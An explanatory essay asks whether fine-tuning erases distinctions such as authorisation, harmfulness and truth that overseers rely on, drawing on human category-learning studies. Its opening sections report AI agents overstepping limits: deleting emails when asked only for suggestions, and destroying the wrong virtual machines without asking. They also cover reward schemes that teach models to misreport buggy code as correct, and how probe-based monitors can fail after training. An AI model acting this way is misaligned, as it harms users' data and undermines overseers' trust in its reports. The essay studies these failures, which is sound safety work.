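# Does fine-tuning erase distinctions that overseers need a model to keep?

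## What is the worry, and what would count as erasing a distinction?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a narrower objective. Developers use it to turn a language model, which has learned to continue text, into one that answers questions, writes working code or carries out tasks on a computer. Any such objective rewards the model for responding to some differences between inputs but not to others, and a few of those others may matter a great deal for safety. People who learn categories sometimes become worse at seeing differences that don't affect which category something belongs to. If something similar happens in models, fine-tuning could weaken distinctions needed by an overseer, meaning a person or monitoring system that has to judge from a model's outputs or internal states whether it is behaving safely.

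### A reward that ignores authorisation

An agent is a language model that acts for people through tools such as a file system or an email account. A developer might fine-tune one on thousands of tasks, giving a reward of 1 when it completes the task and 0 when it does not. Some requests come from users who are not entitled to make them, but the grader never checks this, so deleting a server earns 1 whether the request came from its owner or from someone with no right to ask for it. A way in which requests vary is a relevant dimension if it affects the reward. Difficulty is relevant because an agent that recognises a hard task can spend more steps on it and finish more often, while authorisation is irrelevant.

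Such a grader is easy to write without noticing. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an office worker who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a sensible list, but it also archives and deletes some of the emails itself. A grader that checks only the list gives full marks. When the researchers judged completion and authorisation separately over 6,864 runs, agents overstepped what the user had authorised in 19.2% of them.

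OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released that July, describes a case in which a user authorised a model to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The model could not find those names where it looked, so it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, and may have destroyed uncommitted work on one of them. OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to "overeagerness to complete the task". The behaviour is avoidable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a later model, reports a test in which the new model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

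A model may fail to act on a distinction because it never received the information it needed, and this should be ruled out before training is blamed. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) audited four open-source programs that connect models to chat channels and tools, and found that none gave the model a stable user identifier or a list of what the user may do. It also tested ten models current in spring 2026 on 135 pairs of requests in which a single field, such as the verified author of a memo, determines whether the agent should act. With the field hidden, the two requests in a pair are identical in the model's input, so no training could help it tell them apart, and the models carried out both requests in 55% of pairs. With the field visible, the models handled both requests correctly in 49% of pairs, up from 5.8% when it was hidden. Training could still explain many of the failures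 in the other 51%.

A developer can also make authority count. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning* does this by scoring every action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority, among them changing data, reaching outside the environment and reading secrets. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) takes the highest level reached on each during a run, subtracts the level the task needs, and penalises whatever is left over. (Strictly, this measures what the task needs and not who asked for it, but an agent that deletes emails when asked for a list would pay for it.)

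### What fine-tuning changes

A language model contains billions of numbers called weights, and training adjusts them slightly so that the model's outputs score better. The main kinds of fine-tuning differ in where the score comes from.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts and target answers, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to those answers by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability. If the target answers never vary with authorisation, training teaches the model to answer the same way regardless of authorisation.

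Preference-based fine-tuning starts with people comparing two answers and choosing the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second model to predict these choices and uses its predictions as the reward, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but uses no second model to predict choices, and instead adjusts the weights directly on the comparisons.

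In reward-based fine-tuning, a program can grade the model's answers. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a model that has to say whether a piece of code is correct. A test can confirm the answer "buggy" if the model supplies an input on which the code fails, but no test can confirm "correct". The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

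Suppose that, under that rule, the agent in the opening case makes eight attempts at a task where deleting the server is unauthorised. It deletes the server in six and refuses in two. The rewards average 0.75, so each deletion scores 0.25 above the average and each refusal 0.75 below it. The same split on an authorised deletion would give the same scores. Training therefore pushes the agent towards deleting the server in both cases and penalises correct refusals. This is a reason to expect the agent's behaviour to stop depending on authorisation, but not yet a reason to expect the model to lose the information internally.

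Any of these methods can adjust all the weights or train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which needs fewer computing resources. The adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to each original weight matrix, and training changes only the thin matrices. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 numbers to train, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Although this restricts the form of the change, the effects on behaviour can still be large. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained a rank-16 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, on 1,600 ordinary instructions and answers. The model refused to explain how to rob a bank before this training, but afterwards it began its answer with a plan for the robbery.

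### Reading a distinction from hidden states

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B a hidden state has 4,096 numbers. Later layers work only from these vectors, so if the hidden states for authorised and unauthorised requests have become the same at every token, the rest of the model cannot treat the requests differently.

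To test whether a property is present in a model's hidden states, researchers use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read the property from those states. They record the hidden states for a few hundred labelled inputs and fit a weight vector *w* and an offset *b* so that the score *w·x + b* is high for one class and low for the other. The score changes only when a hidden state moves along *w*, so the state can move far in a perpendicular direction without affecting it (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*). OpenAI already runs classifiers of this general type on the activations of two of its GPT-5.6 models in sensitive domains, where they can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still generating it.

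How well a probe separates two classes depends on how far apart their averages are and how much individual cases scatter. The measure d′ ("d-prime") combines the two. It is the distance between the class averages divided by their pooled standard deviation:

d′ = (average of class A − average of class B) / pooled standard deviation

Suppose for simplicity that the agent's hidden state has just two numbers. The first tends to be higher for hard requests than for easy ones, and the second tends to be higher for authorised requests than for unauthorised ones. For each number, the averages of the two classes are 2 apart and the standard deviation within each class is 1, so d′ is 2. The developer then fine-tunes the agent on the reward for completing tasks. Afterwards, the averages are 4 apart for difficulty and 0.5 apart for authorisation. The standard deviations are still 1, so the d′ values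 are now 4 and 0.5.

Fine-tuning makes an overseer who reads authorisation from the second number much less accurate. If the scatter follows a bell curve and the overseer draws the line midway between the averages, the share of requests classified correctly drops from 84% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. A monitor in use would probably have to keep false alarms rare. If it may flag only 5% of authorised requests, it catches 64% of the unauthorised ones before fine-tuning and 13% after. Meanwhile, accuracy in judging difficulty rises from 84% to 98%. The agent has got better at its job, so a developer who tracks only completed tasks would see nothing wrong.

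### Erased, moved or unread

A d′ as low as 0.5 could have more than one cause. The averages may have moved closer together, or the difference between them may be as large as ever but point in a new direction, which the old probe only partly detects. In the toy case, with equal scatter in every direction, turning the authorisation difference by about 75 degrees would cut the old probe's d′ from 2 to 0.5, while a newly fitted probe would still find 2. It is also possible that every probe works as before but the agent has stopped acting on the information the probes detect.

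These possibilities need separate names. A distinction is erased if no tested probe recovers it from the fine-tuned model. It has moved if a probe fitted before fine-tuning fails and only one trained anew on the fine-tuned model succeeds. It is unread if it is still decodable but no longer governs the output. In the clean version of each case the agent does the same bad thing:

| Outcome | d′, probe fitted before | d′, probe fitted after | Unauthorised request to delete a server | What needs repair |
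|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | about 0 | about 0 | Agent deletes it | The distinction itself |
| Moved | about 0 | 2 | Agent deletes it | The probe, and any later layer that still relies on the old direction |
| Unread | 2 | 2 | Agent deletes it | The link from hidden state to action |

If the distinction is gone, the developer has to teach it again, using training data in which authorisation changes the reward, or go back to an earlier version of the model. Until then, no monitor on the hidden states will help. A check in the surrounding software can block unauthorised calls, but it can't make the agent carry out authorised ones. Siu and colleagues calculated that blocking every unauthorised call would raise the share of pairs with both halves right only from 49% to 63%.

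If a distinction has moved, the overseer needs a few hundred labelled examples and a new probe. The agent's behaviour may not need fixing. If the later layers changed along with the hidden states, the agent still refuses unauthorised requests and only the monitor has broken. The table shows the case in which the later layers did not change. If a distinction is unread, the old monitor still works and can block requests while the developer retrains the agent to act on information it already carries.

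Confusing these does harm, and how much depends on the direction of the mistake. A developer who mistakes an unread distinction for an erased one discards a working monitor and retrains the model more heavily than necessary. The opposite mistake leaves people trusting a monitor that picks up mostly noise.

Real cases rarely fit the table cleanly. Tsatsos found that further training had turned the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the old probes still worked about as well as before. The distinction, in the sense defined above, had therefore stayed in place even though the hidden states had moved. A single case can also mix outcomes. Cao and colleagues tested probes for harmful requests at the last token before the answer begins, in models whose refusals had weakened. The old probe typically kept 38% of its original d′, and a newly trained one 67%. Part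 of the loss at that token was therefore a move, and retraining the probe did not recover the rest.

### The distinctions overseers need

Authorisation is a convenient example because it is easy to leave out of a reward. Overseers need a model to keep several other distinctions, and for each one, some common kind of training does not reward the model for keeping it.

One such distinction is whether a request is harmful or harmless. A monitor needs it to screen requests, and the model needs it to decide what to refuse. Everyday instruction data contains almost nothing to refuse, as the bank robbery example showed. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning, a probe for whether a request is harmful still scored 0.98, while the score of a probe for whether the model would refuse it collapsed. This looks like an unread distinction.

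Overseers also need a model to keep the distinction between true and false, because they increasingly rely on models to report on work that nobody has time to check. In the code-checking task above, rewarding the model for answering "correct" when the answer can't be verified can teach it to call buggy programs correct. Bottman and Oblomkov used the same kind of reward on small logic puzzles. In one setting where honesty collapsed, a probe fitted before the training could still distinguish true from false.

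A related distinction is between what a model knows and what it does not. Someone deciding whether to act on an answer wants to know if the model is guessing. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports that, before a model has written a word, a linear probe can separate questions it knows from questions it reliably fails. In three models, the probe ranked a known question above an unknown one 89% to 95% of the time. The d′ of 2 in the toy example corresponds to 92%, which is within that range. An objective that scores only the final answer may not reward a model for showing whether it knows the answer or is guessing.

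The last distinction is between perspectives. Reasonable people disagree on many questions, and a model that serves all of them has to tell which answer fits which outlook. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, fine-tuned models towards one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. The models became harder to steer to the other side, even with explicit instructions, and most of the time they also failed to recognise which answer expressed it. This looks more like losing the distinction than failing to use it, although a wrong answer is weaker evidence about what a model's hidden states contain than a probe that fails to find the distinction there.

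Whether fine-tuning erases any of these distinctions is an empirical question. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) studied whether task-irrelevant information in small image classifiers is "suppressed, or just ignored". They trained networks from scratch to classify pictures by shape, texture or colour, and found that training partly suppressed the features that did not matter for the task. Those features became harder to decode than in an untrained network, but could still be decoded at above-chance accuracy.

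Whether fine-tuning erases a distinction or only stops the model from expressing it in its output may depend on how long training lasts. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, taught small models an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that lacked some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules but could still interpret them in context. That ability deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training.

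Whether fine-tuning erases a distinction may also depend on the distinction. Harmfulness is usually apparent from the wording of a request, and models practise recognising it in all kinds of text. Authorisation can depend on a single header field, even when the requests are otherwise identical. Evidence that a model can still recognise harmfulness after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about whether it can still recognise authorisation.

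## What does learning categories do to human perception?

The suspicion that fine-tuning might weaken a distinction comes partly from psychology. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied whether people's categories affect how well they can tell things apart. The best-known early experiments were on speech.

### Labels and speech sounds

In 1957 Alvin Liberman and three colleagues synthesised a series of syllables running in equal steps from "be" through "de" to "ge". Each step slightly changed how one of the voice's resonances rose or fell at the start of the syllable. English speakers who labelled the syllables switched quickly from "be" to "de" around the fourth sound and from "de" to "ge" around the ninth or tenth, as Goldstone and Hendrickson recount in *Categorical perception* (2009).

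The researchers then tested discrimination by playing listeners sound A, sound B and sound X, which was identical to either A or B, and asking which one X matched. Listeners did better when A and B lay on opposite sides of a label boundary than when both lay on the same side, even though the physical difference between A and B was just as large. Psychologists call this effect categorical perception.

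Perhaps listeners keep nothing of a sound except its label. With only two categories, this makes an exact prediction. Let p1 be the probability that a listener labels one of the sounds "be", and p2 the probability for the other. The listener labels A, B and X in turn. If A and B end up with different labels, the listener picks whichever one shares its label with X. If they end up with the same label, the listener guesses. Adding up the possible combinations gives:

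P(correct) = [1 + (p1 − p2)²] / 2

Suppose people call one sound "be" 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. The difference is 0.8, its square is 0.64, and the listener should match X correctly 82% of the time. If people call the two sounds "be" 100% and 90% of the time, the prediction is 50.5%, barely better than guessing. On this account, the category would erase the differences inside it.

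Listeners do better than the formula predicts. Goldstone and Hendrickson report that it rarely fits the data, and that both adults and infants can tell apart sounds within a category better than chance. Differences within a category also affect how people recognise spoken words. The formula fits better when listeners have to remember the sounds for longer, which suggests that acoustic detail fades from memory faster than the label.

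Even the peak in discrimination at a category boundary is weaker evidence for categorical perception than it seems. The psychologist Dominic Massaro built a model that predicts better discrimination across a boundary than within a category, even though its perceptual information stays fully continuous. In *The myth of categorical perception*, McMurray (2022) argues against the classic account of speech perception altogether.

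Speech also makes the effect of learning hard to isolate, because nobody tested Liberman's listeners before they knew English. Four-month-old infants are already more sensitive to some acoustic differences at the same points as adults, so language boundaries may have formed where hearing was already sharp. Learning clearly plays some part, since English speakers who practise a foreign contrast develop a peak in sensitivity at its boundary, and Japanese speakers struggle with "r" and "l", which English separates and Japanese does not. But to measure how much learning adds, an experimenter has to teach people new categories and compare them with people who never learned them, or with themselves before training.

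### Sixteen squares

Goldstone (1994), in *Influences of categorization on perceptual discrimination*, tested this with sixteen squares, made by combining four sizes with four brightnesses. Some participants learned to sort the squares into two categories by brightness, so size was irrelevant. Others learned to sort them by size, and a control group had no training. Everyone then saw pairs of squares and judged whether the two were identical. Squares that differed were one step apart in either size or brightness, and Goldstone made the steps small enough that people often missed them.

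Goldstone scored these judgements with d′, the measure introduced above for probes. Here d′ is calculated from how often a person answers "different" when the squares differ and how often they give that answer when the squares are identical. It is 0 when the two rates are equal.

People who had sorted by a dimension had a higher d′ along all of it than both the control group and people who had learned to ignore it. This improvement in discrimination along a relevant dimension after category learning is called acquired distinctiveness. The gain was largest between the second and third values, where the category boundary lay, so training had also produced a categorical perception effect, this time at a boundary the experimenter had chosen.

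The opposite change is acquired equivalence: worsened discrimination along an irrelevant dimension, or within a category, after category learning. In four experiments Goldstone found one case of it, on brightness when brightness was irrelevant. It never appeared within a relevant dimension, so two squares on the same side of a learned brightness boundary did not become harder to tell apart. Where the loss did occur it was not small. Folstein, Palmeri and Gauthier (2014), in *Perceptual advantage for category-relevant perceptual dimensions*, put it at 0.73 standard deviations, against 1.11 and 0.82 for the boundary effects on brightness and size. (These figures compare changes with the scatter in people's scores, so they are not in units of d′.)

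Whether learning categories makes people less sensitive to a dimension may depend on how easily they can ignore it. Size and brightness are separable dimensions, meaning people can easily attend to one and ignore the other. Brightness and saturation (how vivid a colour is) are integral, meaning people find it hard or impossible to attend to one alone. Goldstone found no loss of sensitivity, known as acquired equivalence, with integral dimensions. According to Op de Beeck, Wagemans and Vogels in *The Effect of Category Learning on the Representation of Shape*, the benefit of training instead spread to the dimension people were supposed to ignore.

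Op de Beeck and colleagues found a similar difference in their own experiments, published in 2003. When shapes varied in curvature and in the ratio of width to length, which are separable dimensions, category learning improved discrimination of the relevant dimension compared with the irrelevant one. It had no such effect on shapes with wavy outlines, whose dimensions the experimenters could define mathematically but people could not see separately.

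### Imaginary cells, chicks and faces

Livingston, Andrews and Harnad (1998), in *Categorical Perception Effects Induced by Category Learning*, got nearly the reverse of Goldstone's result. They drew imaginary microorganisms called Gexes and Zofs, which differed in the length of their hairlike projections and the shape of a headlike part. Eight people learned the two categories and eight did not. All sixteen then rated pairs of drawings from 1 (most similar) to 9 (least similar).

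Learning the categories made members of the same category seem more alike. Learners rated two Gexes 1.3 points more alike than the controls did, and two Zofs 1.8 points more alike. The two groups' ratings of a Gex paired with a Zof did not differ reliably.

The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment using categories with overlapping features, although the compression was reliable for only one of the two categories. The pattern appeared again with drawings of day-old chicks' genitals, which participants believed were the larynxes of two monkey species.

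Livingston and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the discriminations may help explain why Goldstone's laboratory found mostly stretching and theirs found only compression. Goldstone's neighbouring squares were barely distinguishable, so people had to get better at telling them apart to sort them correctly. The differences between the cells in the Livingston study were easy to see from the start, and learners could do the task by ignoring differences within a category.

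Similarity ratings and discrimination tests also measure different things. A person can rate two cells as more alike and still see that they are not identical. Livingston and colleagues chose ratings partly because they expected similarity to change even where discrimination does not. The compression they found is therefore weak evidence that anyone lost the ability to tell the cells apart.

It also tells us little about a dimension that training ignores, because both features of the cells predicted the category. The chick drawings come closer to testing this, since they varied in many ways at once. Controls' ratings depended heavily on the number of beadlike structures in a drawing, whereas learners' ratings depended mostly on the shape of the central structure, the feature that separates the sexes. It seems the learners had stopped giving the beads much weight. But this comes from a separate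 statistical reconstruction of each group's ratings, and nobody tested whether learners had become worse at seeing the beads.

In *The sensitization and differentiation of dimensions during category learning*, Goldstone and Steyvers (2001) blended photographs of faces to create two artificial dimensions. Each dimension ran gradually from one person's face to another's, using a different pair of people, and every blended face had a value on both. People learned to sort the faces by one dimension while ignoring the other.

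Learning one rule helped people learn another in which the dimensions swapped roles, so that they had to sort by the one they had just been ignoring. It did not help them learn a rule that cut diagonally across both dimensions. Goldstone and Steyvers concluded that people had learned to separate two dimensions they had at first perceived as fused. This is hard to reconcile with the simple view that ignoring a dimension destroys it, although having ignored a dimension can also slow later learning.

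Folstein and colleagues count the face study among those that found acquired equivalence. They also point out that Goldstone and Steyvers measured the gains on the relevant dimension with a second sorting task, not a test of whether people could see a difference. In *Adaptation aftereffects reveal how categorization training changes the encoding of face identity*, Soto, Escobar and Salan (2020) question whether such training creates new dimensions. They had people look at one face for several seconds and measured how this shifted their perception of the next. The pattern of shifts suggested that training had strengthened the way people already encoded faces.

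### A direct test of shrinking

In 2014, Folstein and colleagues looked for stretching, shrinking and boundary effects using shape and motion, two dimensions that different areas of the brain process. Their stimuli were Greebles, invented creatures that varied between two body shapes and swept from side to side at various angles. Of the 22 participants, 12 learned to sort by motion and 10 by shape. Before and after two training sessions, everyone took a same-different test on Greebles that did not appear in the training.

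Discrimination improved on the relevant dimension (t = 2.7, p = 0.01) but did not change reliably on the irrelevant one (t = −0.42, p = 0.68). Here t is the average change in d′ divided by its uncertainty, and p is the probability of a change at least that large if training had no effect. There was no extra gain at the category boundary (t = 0.21, p = 0.84).

A null result from 22 people could mean that the experiment was too small. The researchers calculated that they needed 17 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a loss as large as Goldstone's on brightness, and 9 or 14 to detect boundary effects as large as his. With 22, they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.62 standard deviations, but an effect of 0.2 would have been far too small to detect. The result is therefore fairly good evidence against a loss of the size Goldstone found, at least for these stimuli, but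 almost no evidence against a slight one.

Practice could also have hidden a loss. All the participants learned to sort the Greebles, so their scores can't be used to isolate the effect of practice. Repeated exposure can make all the stimuli look more distinct, "like an expanding universe", according to *Category learning can alter perception and its neural correlates* (Pérez-Gay Juárez, Sicotte and colleagues, 2019). If practice improved discrimination on both dimensions, it might have cancelled out a small loss on the irrelevant one, producing a flat result.

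Pérez-Gay Juárez and colleagues separated the effect of learning categories from the effect of exposure by making the categories hard to learn. Participants saw 400 black-and-white textures and had to work out from feedback which were "Kalamites" and which were "Lakamites". About half succeeded. Afterwards, these learners judged textures from different categories to be more different than before and, to a lesser extent, textures from the same category to be more alike. The people who failed had seen just as many textures and received just as much feedback, but their judgements did not change significantly. The researchers replicated the result in an independent experiment. Exposure alone can't explain the change, but the two groups weren't randomly assigned, so they may also have differed in attentiveness or skill.

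Folstein and colleagues also surveyed earlier experiments. The table combines their survey with the studies described above. It lists shrinking of an irrelevant dimension separately from shrinking within a category, because both are called acquired equivalence.

| Change after learning | Found with | Looked for and not found with |
|---|---|---|
| Stretching of the relevant dimension | Squares, curved shapes, morphed faces and objects, moving Greebles | Shapes with wavy outlines |
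| Shrinking of an irrelevant dimension | Squares (one case), morphed faces | Curved shapes, morphed objects, moving Greebles |
| Shrinking within a category | Drawings of cells and chicks, textures (all from ratings) | Squares, moving Greebles |
| Extra stretching at the boundary | Squares, colours, line gratings, morphed faces | Curved shapes, many morphed objects, moving Greebles |

The evidence that learning categories stretches relevant dimensions is clearly better than the evidence that it shrinks irrelevant ones. In the toy agent from the opening section, d′ rose for difficulty and fell for authorisation. The human evidence gives good reason to expect something like the rise, but much weaker reason to expect the fall. Stretching is also easy to mistake for shrinking. If people become better at seeing size while their sensitivity to brightness stays the same, their sensitivity to brightness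 will look reduced by comparison.

This is only modest reassurance about models. The participants trained for one or a few hours, and they still used brightness in everyday life, for example to cross roads and choose ripe fruit. A model being fine-tuned may have no other use for a distinction that is irrelevant to its task, and its training can continue much longer. The human experiments show that people can learn categories without measurably losing the ability to perceive irrelevant distinctions, but not how much training would cause such a loss.

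### Perception, attention or naming

If someone who has learned a category now judges two of its members to be more alike, they may see less of the difference, see it as well as before but give it less weight, or go by the shared name. In the terms used above for models, only the first would resemble an erased distinction, and the others would be closer to an unread one. Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued in 2016 that many experiments said to show effects on perception cannot separate perception from memory and judgement.

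Some of the best evidence that people use names to tell things apart comes from colour. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue. In a 2007 experiment by Jonathan Winawer and colleagues, Russian speakers were better than English speakers at rapidly telling apart blues that have different names in Russian but not in English. The advantage disappeared when they had to do a verbal task at the same time, but not when the task was spatial (recounted in George and Oltean, 2019, *Disentangling the effects of attentional weighting and associative mediation in perceptual learning*). The Russian speakers seem to have been silently naming the colours, because a permanent change in how they saw blue should have helped them even during the verbal task.

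Brain evidence on colour supports the same conclusion. Goldstone and Hendrickson report that categorical effects are stronger in adults' left hemisphere, which handles most language, but stronger in the right hemisphere of infants who can't yet talk. In toddlers, the effects appear on the left for colours whose names they know and on the right for other colours. De Leeuw (2016) notes that finding categorical perception at all can depend on whether people have verbal labels available during the test, how the experimenter measures it and how the stimuli were made.

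George and Oltean tried to separate naming from attention, by which they mean a change in how much weight each dimension gets. Their patterns varied in the brightness of a grey square and in the horizontal and vertical position of a white bar across it. Only two of these three dimensions determined a pattern's category. Changing either one alone moved the pattern into the other category, while changing both kept it in the same category.

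Two patterns that differ on both relevant dimensions have the same label, while two that differ on one relevant and one irrelevant dimension have different labels. If people go by labels, the first pair should be harder to tell apart than the second. If people give more weight to relevant dimensions, the first pair should be easier to tell apart. The researchers could estimate both effects by combining these comparisons with simpler ones in which only one dimension differed.

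In the first experiment, 20 of 40 participants learned the categories well enough for analysis. Their d′ was 0.46 higher for differences on a relevant dimension than for differences on the irrelevant one (p = 0.011), and 0.13 higher when the items had different labels (p = 0.064). The label effect could be real but small. The experiment had no untrained group, so the larger effect could come from stretching of the relevant dimensions, shrinking of the irrelevant one, or both.

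Other results are hard to explain by naming alone. In a 2001 experiment, Goldstone and two colleagues found that people came to see objects in the same category as more similar to each other, and also as more alike in how similar they were to neutral objects. The neutral objects had not been categorised, so they had no category name for people to go by. Folstein and colleagues report that the advantage of a relevant dimension persists for several days without further training, so it need not depend on a strategy that people have just been using.

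Dubova and Goldstone (2021), in *The Influences of Category Learning on Perceptual Reconstructions*, used a task that required little memory. Participants learned to categorise pictures of fish and, on some trials, adjusted a second picture until it matched a fish that was still on the screen. Category learning affected their matches even though they were not relying on a remembered fish. However, they still had to decide when the two pictures matched, so part of the effect might come from that decision.

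Brain recordings suggest that the changes occur at several stages of processing. Pérez-Gay Juárez and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp during training. In people who learned the categories, but not in those who failed to, they found changes in an early response over the visual areas, which researchers usually interpret as perceptual, and in a later response usually associated with decisions. The early response varied with how different the categories had come to look.

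In an earlier brain-imaging study, Folstein and colleagues taught people to categorise cars, then scanned them while they judged only whether two cars appeared in the same place. A brain region responds less to the second of two pictures when it registers them as the same. In visual areas, the response dropped less when the cars differed on the dimension that had been relevant in training than when they differed on the other dimension. The cells in these areas therefore distinguished the cars better along the relevant dimension, even though the task no longer required it. Recordings from single neurons in monkeys also found stronger responses to features that had mattered for a category.

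Naming probably does not explain all of these results, and some change in visual processing is plausible. But nearly all of the brain evidence concerns either a better response to the relevant dimension or a difference between responses to relevant and irrelevant dimensions. Neither measures whether visual areas lost information about a dimension that people had learned to ignore.

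## What does it cost people to have learned to ignore something?

Someone who has learned to ignore brightness may see it as well as before but be slow to use it when it becomes relevant again. The discrimination tests described above can miss this slowness because the experimenter asks people directly whether two things differ. To detect it, the experimenter has to make the ignored dimension useful again without telling people, then measure how long they take to notice.

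### How a dimension can stop mattering

Kruschke, in *ALCOVE*, described a small neural network that learns categories in many of the ways people do. ALCOVE stores each training item as a point whose coordinates are its values on dimensions such as size and brightness, and it classifies a new item by its similarity to the stored ones. Each dimension k has an attention weight, αk, which sets how much a difference on that dimension counts. The similarity of items x and y is

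s = exp(−c Σ αk|xk − yk|)

where |xk − yk| is the difference between the items on dimension k, the sum runs over all dimensions, and the constant c sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Identical items have a similarity of 1.

When c = 1 and α is 0.5 on the irrelevant dimension, two items that are one unit apart on that dimension and equal on all the others have a similarity of 0.61. If learning lowers α to 0.1, their similarity rises to 0.90, and the model treats them almost as a single item. Their coordinates have not changed, so raising α back to 0.5 returns the similarity to 0.61. ALCOVE can therefore stop using a dimension while still encoding every item's value on it.

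Errors move the weights. After each guess the model compares its output with the right answer, and shifts every α slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Galdo, Weichart and colleagues (2022), in *The quest for simplicity in human learning*, write the rule as

new α = old α − γ × (slope of the error with respect to α)

where γ is a learning rate.

A simplified case shows why this lowers the weight of an irrelevant dimension. Four items sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. The two on the left belong to category A and the two on the right to category B, so only the horizontal dimension matters. Each stored item adds its similarity to the presented item to the support for its own category and subtracts it from the support for the other. With c = 1 and both weights at 0.5, when an A item is presented, its own stored copy adds 1 to the support for A,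 the other A item adds 0.61, and the two B items subtract 0.61 and 0.37. The net support for A is 0.63, and the target is 1. If the vertical weight drops to 0.1, the other A item's similarity rises by 0.30, while the B items' similarities rise by a total of only 0.18. The net support rises to 0.75, so the error shrinks.

The full model also learns how much each stored item contributes to each category. In one of Kruschke's simulations, most of this learning happened before attention moved away from the irrelevant dimension. A learner can therefore be fairly accurate before it ignores much.

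Error correction probably explains only part of how people learn to ignore things. Error-driven models predict that attention shifts a lot while mistakes are common and not at all once they stop, but *Emerging Insights from Eye-Movement Research on Category Learning* (Rehder, Blair and colleagues, 2010) describes data showing the opposite. Galdo and colleagues fitted competing models to people's choices and eye movements, and found that people attend to as few dimensions as they can. When two dimensions are equally informative, a purely error-driven model spreads its attention over both, but people tend to settle on one. So people may come to ignore even a useful dimension if another is enough for the task.

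Kruschke (2009), in *Models of Attentional Learning*, argues that selective attention speeds up learning by reducing interference from what the learner already knows and by improving generalisation. But ignoring a difference can slow later learning. With similarity at 0.90, whatever ALCOVE learns about one item carries over almost fully to the other. If the two suddenly need different answers, what it learns about one largely cancels what it learns about the other until the attention weight on the difference has risen.

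### When the ignored cue starts to matter

The classic animal evidence comes from the psychologist Douglas Lawrence, who published maze experiments with rats in 1949 and 1950. The rats first learned to choose between two alleys using one cue, such as brightness, floor texture or width. They then had to learn to turn one way if both arms of a maze were black and the other way if both were white. A habit of approaching black couldn't help, because both arms were always the same color. But rats that had used brightness before still learned the new rule faster than rats that had used another cue.

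In the later experiment, two cues were present but only one was informative. When Lawrence later made both predict food, the rats relied more on the one that had been informative before. Something about the cue itself had carried over, apart from any particular response to it. But we can't tell from a preference between cues whether the useful one gained influence or the useless one lost it. The human studies of stretching and shrinking have the same ambiguity.

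Aaron Hoffman and Bob Rehder ran a human version in 2010, comparing two ways of learning the same categories. *Predicting Learned Inattention from Attentional Selectivity and Optimization* (2019) describes the design. The items varied on three dimensions. One group learned by classification, predicting the category of a whole item. The other learned by inference, predicting the missing feature of an incomplete item from its category label and remaining features. In the first phase, only dimension 1 separated the two categories. In the next, two new categories differed only on dimension 2. In the last, people had to draw a new contrast between categories that depended on dimension 3.

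People need to watch only one dimension to classify, but may need any of the three to make inferences. When the relevant dimension changed, the classification group had more trouble learning the new contrast than the inference group. Eye-tracking showed that this was because the classification group looked at a dimension much less after it had been irrelevant than they had at the start of the experiment, even when they now needed it.

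Rehder and colleagues attribute the classifiers' difficulty to two causes. The classifiers had attended so narrowly that they never took in many of the categories' features, and their learned inattention then made it harder to shift their attention to the newly relevant information. Only the second is a cost of having learned to ignore something, because people who never took a feature in would have nothing to recall about it even if they were willing to look at it now.

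The 2019 experiment measured the effect of a similar switch. Thirty-eight adults learned to tell apart two kinds of cartoon creature, Flurps and Jalets, with seven features each. One feature, say the tail, predicted the category perfectly. Five others predicted it 80% of the time, and the last, say a button on the neck, was the same on every creature. Halfway through, without warning, the tail became uninformative and the button began to predict the category perfectly.

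To test what people relied on, the researchers showed them hybrids that had the perfect feature of one category and the other features of the rival category. Before the switch, people followed the perfect feature on 88.4% of hybrids. After it, they followed the new perfect feature on 36.6%, and fewer than a quarter of people classified by it. They also looked at the button no more in the last block of the new training than in the first, even though they got feedback on every trial.

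Those figures overstate the harm from inattention. The instructions and feedback had pointed out the perfect feature in the first half, but nothing pointed it out in the second. People also still got 77% of the new training trials right without it, using the features that had not changed. The experiment does show that a learner can keep performing adequately and so have little reason to discover what it is missing.

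Yim and Sloutsky (2013), in *The Role of Category Structure in Category Learning*, used flower-like figures with six coloured shapes around a hexagon. For 33 adults, the shape at one position defined the category, and halfway through, the defining position changed. Accuracy dropped sharply at the switch. For another 42 adults, two positions defined the category, and accuracy did not drop reliably, though these categories were also much easier.

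This is fairly weak evidence of slow relearning, because accuracy would drop at the switch to any new category, whether or not people had learned to ignore its defining position. Comparing how they learned the two categories is a better test, and average accuracy did not differ reliably between the first half (92%) and the second (87%). Hoffman and Rehder's comparison of two training tasks is more convincing because both groups went through the same changes.

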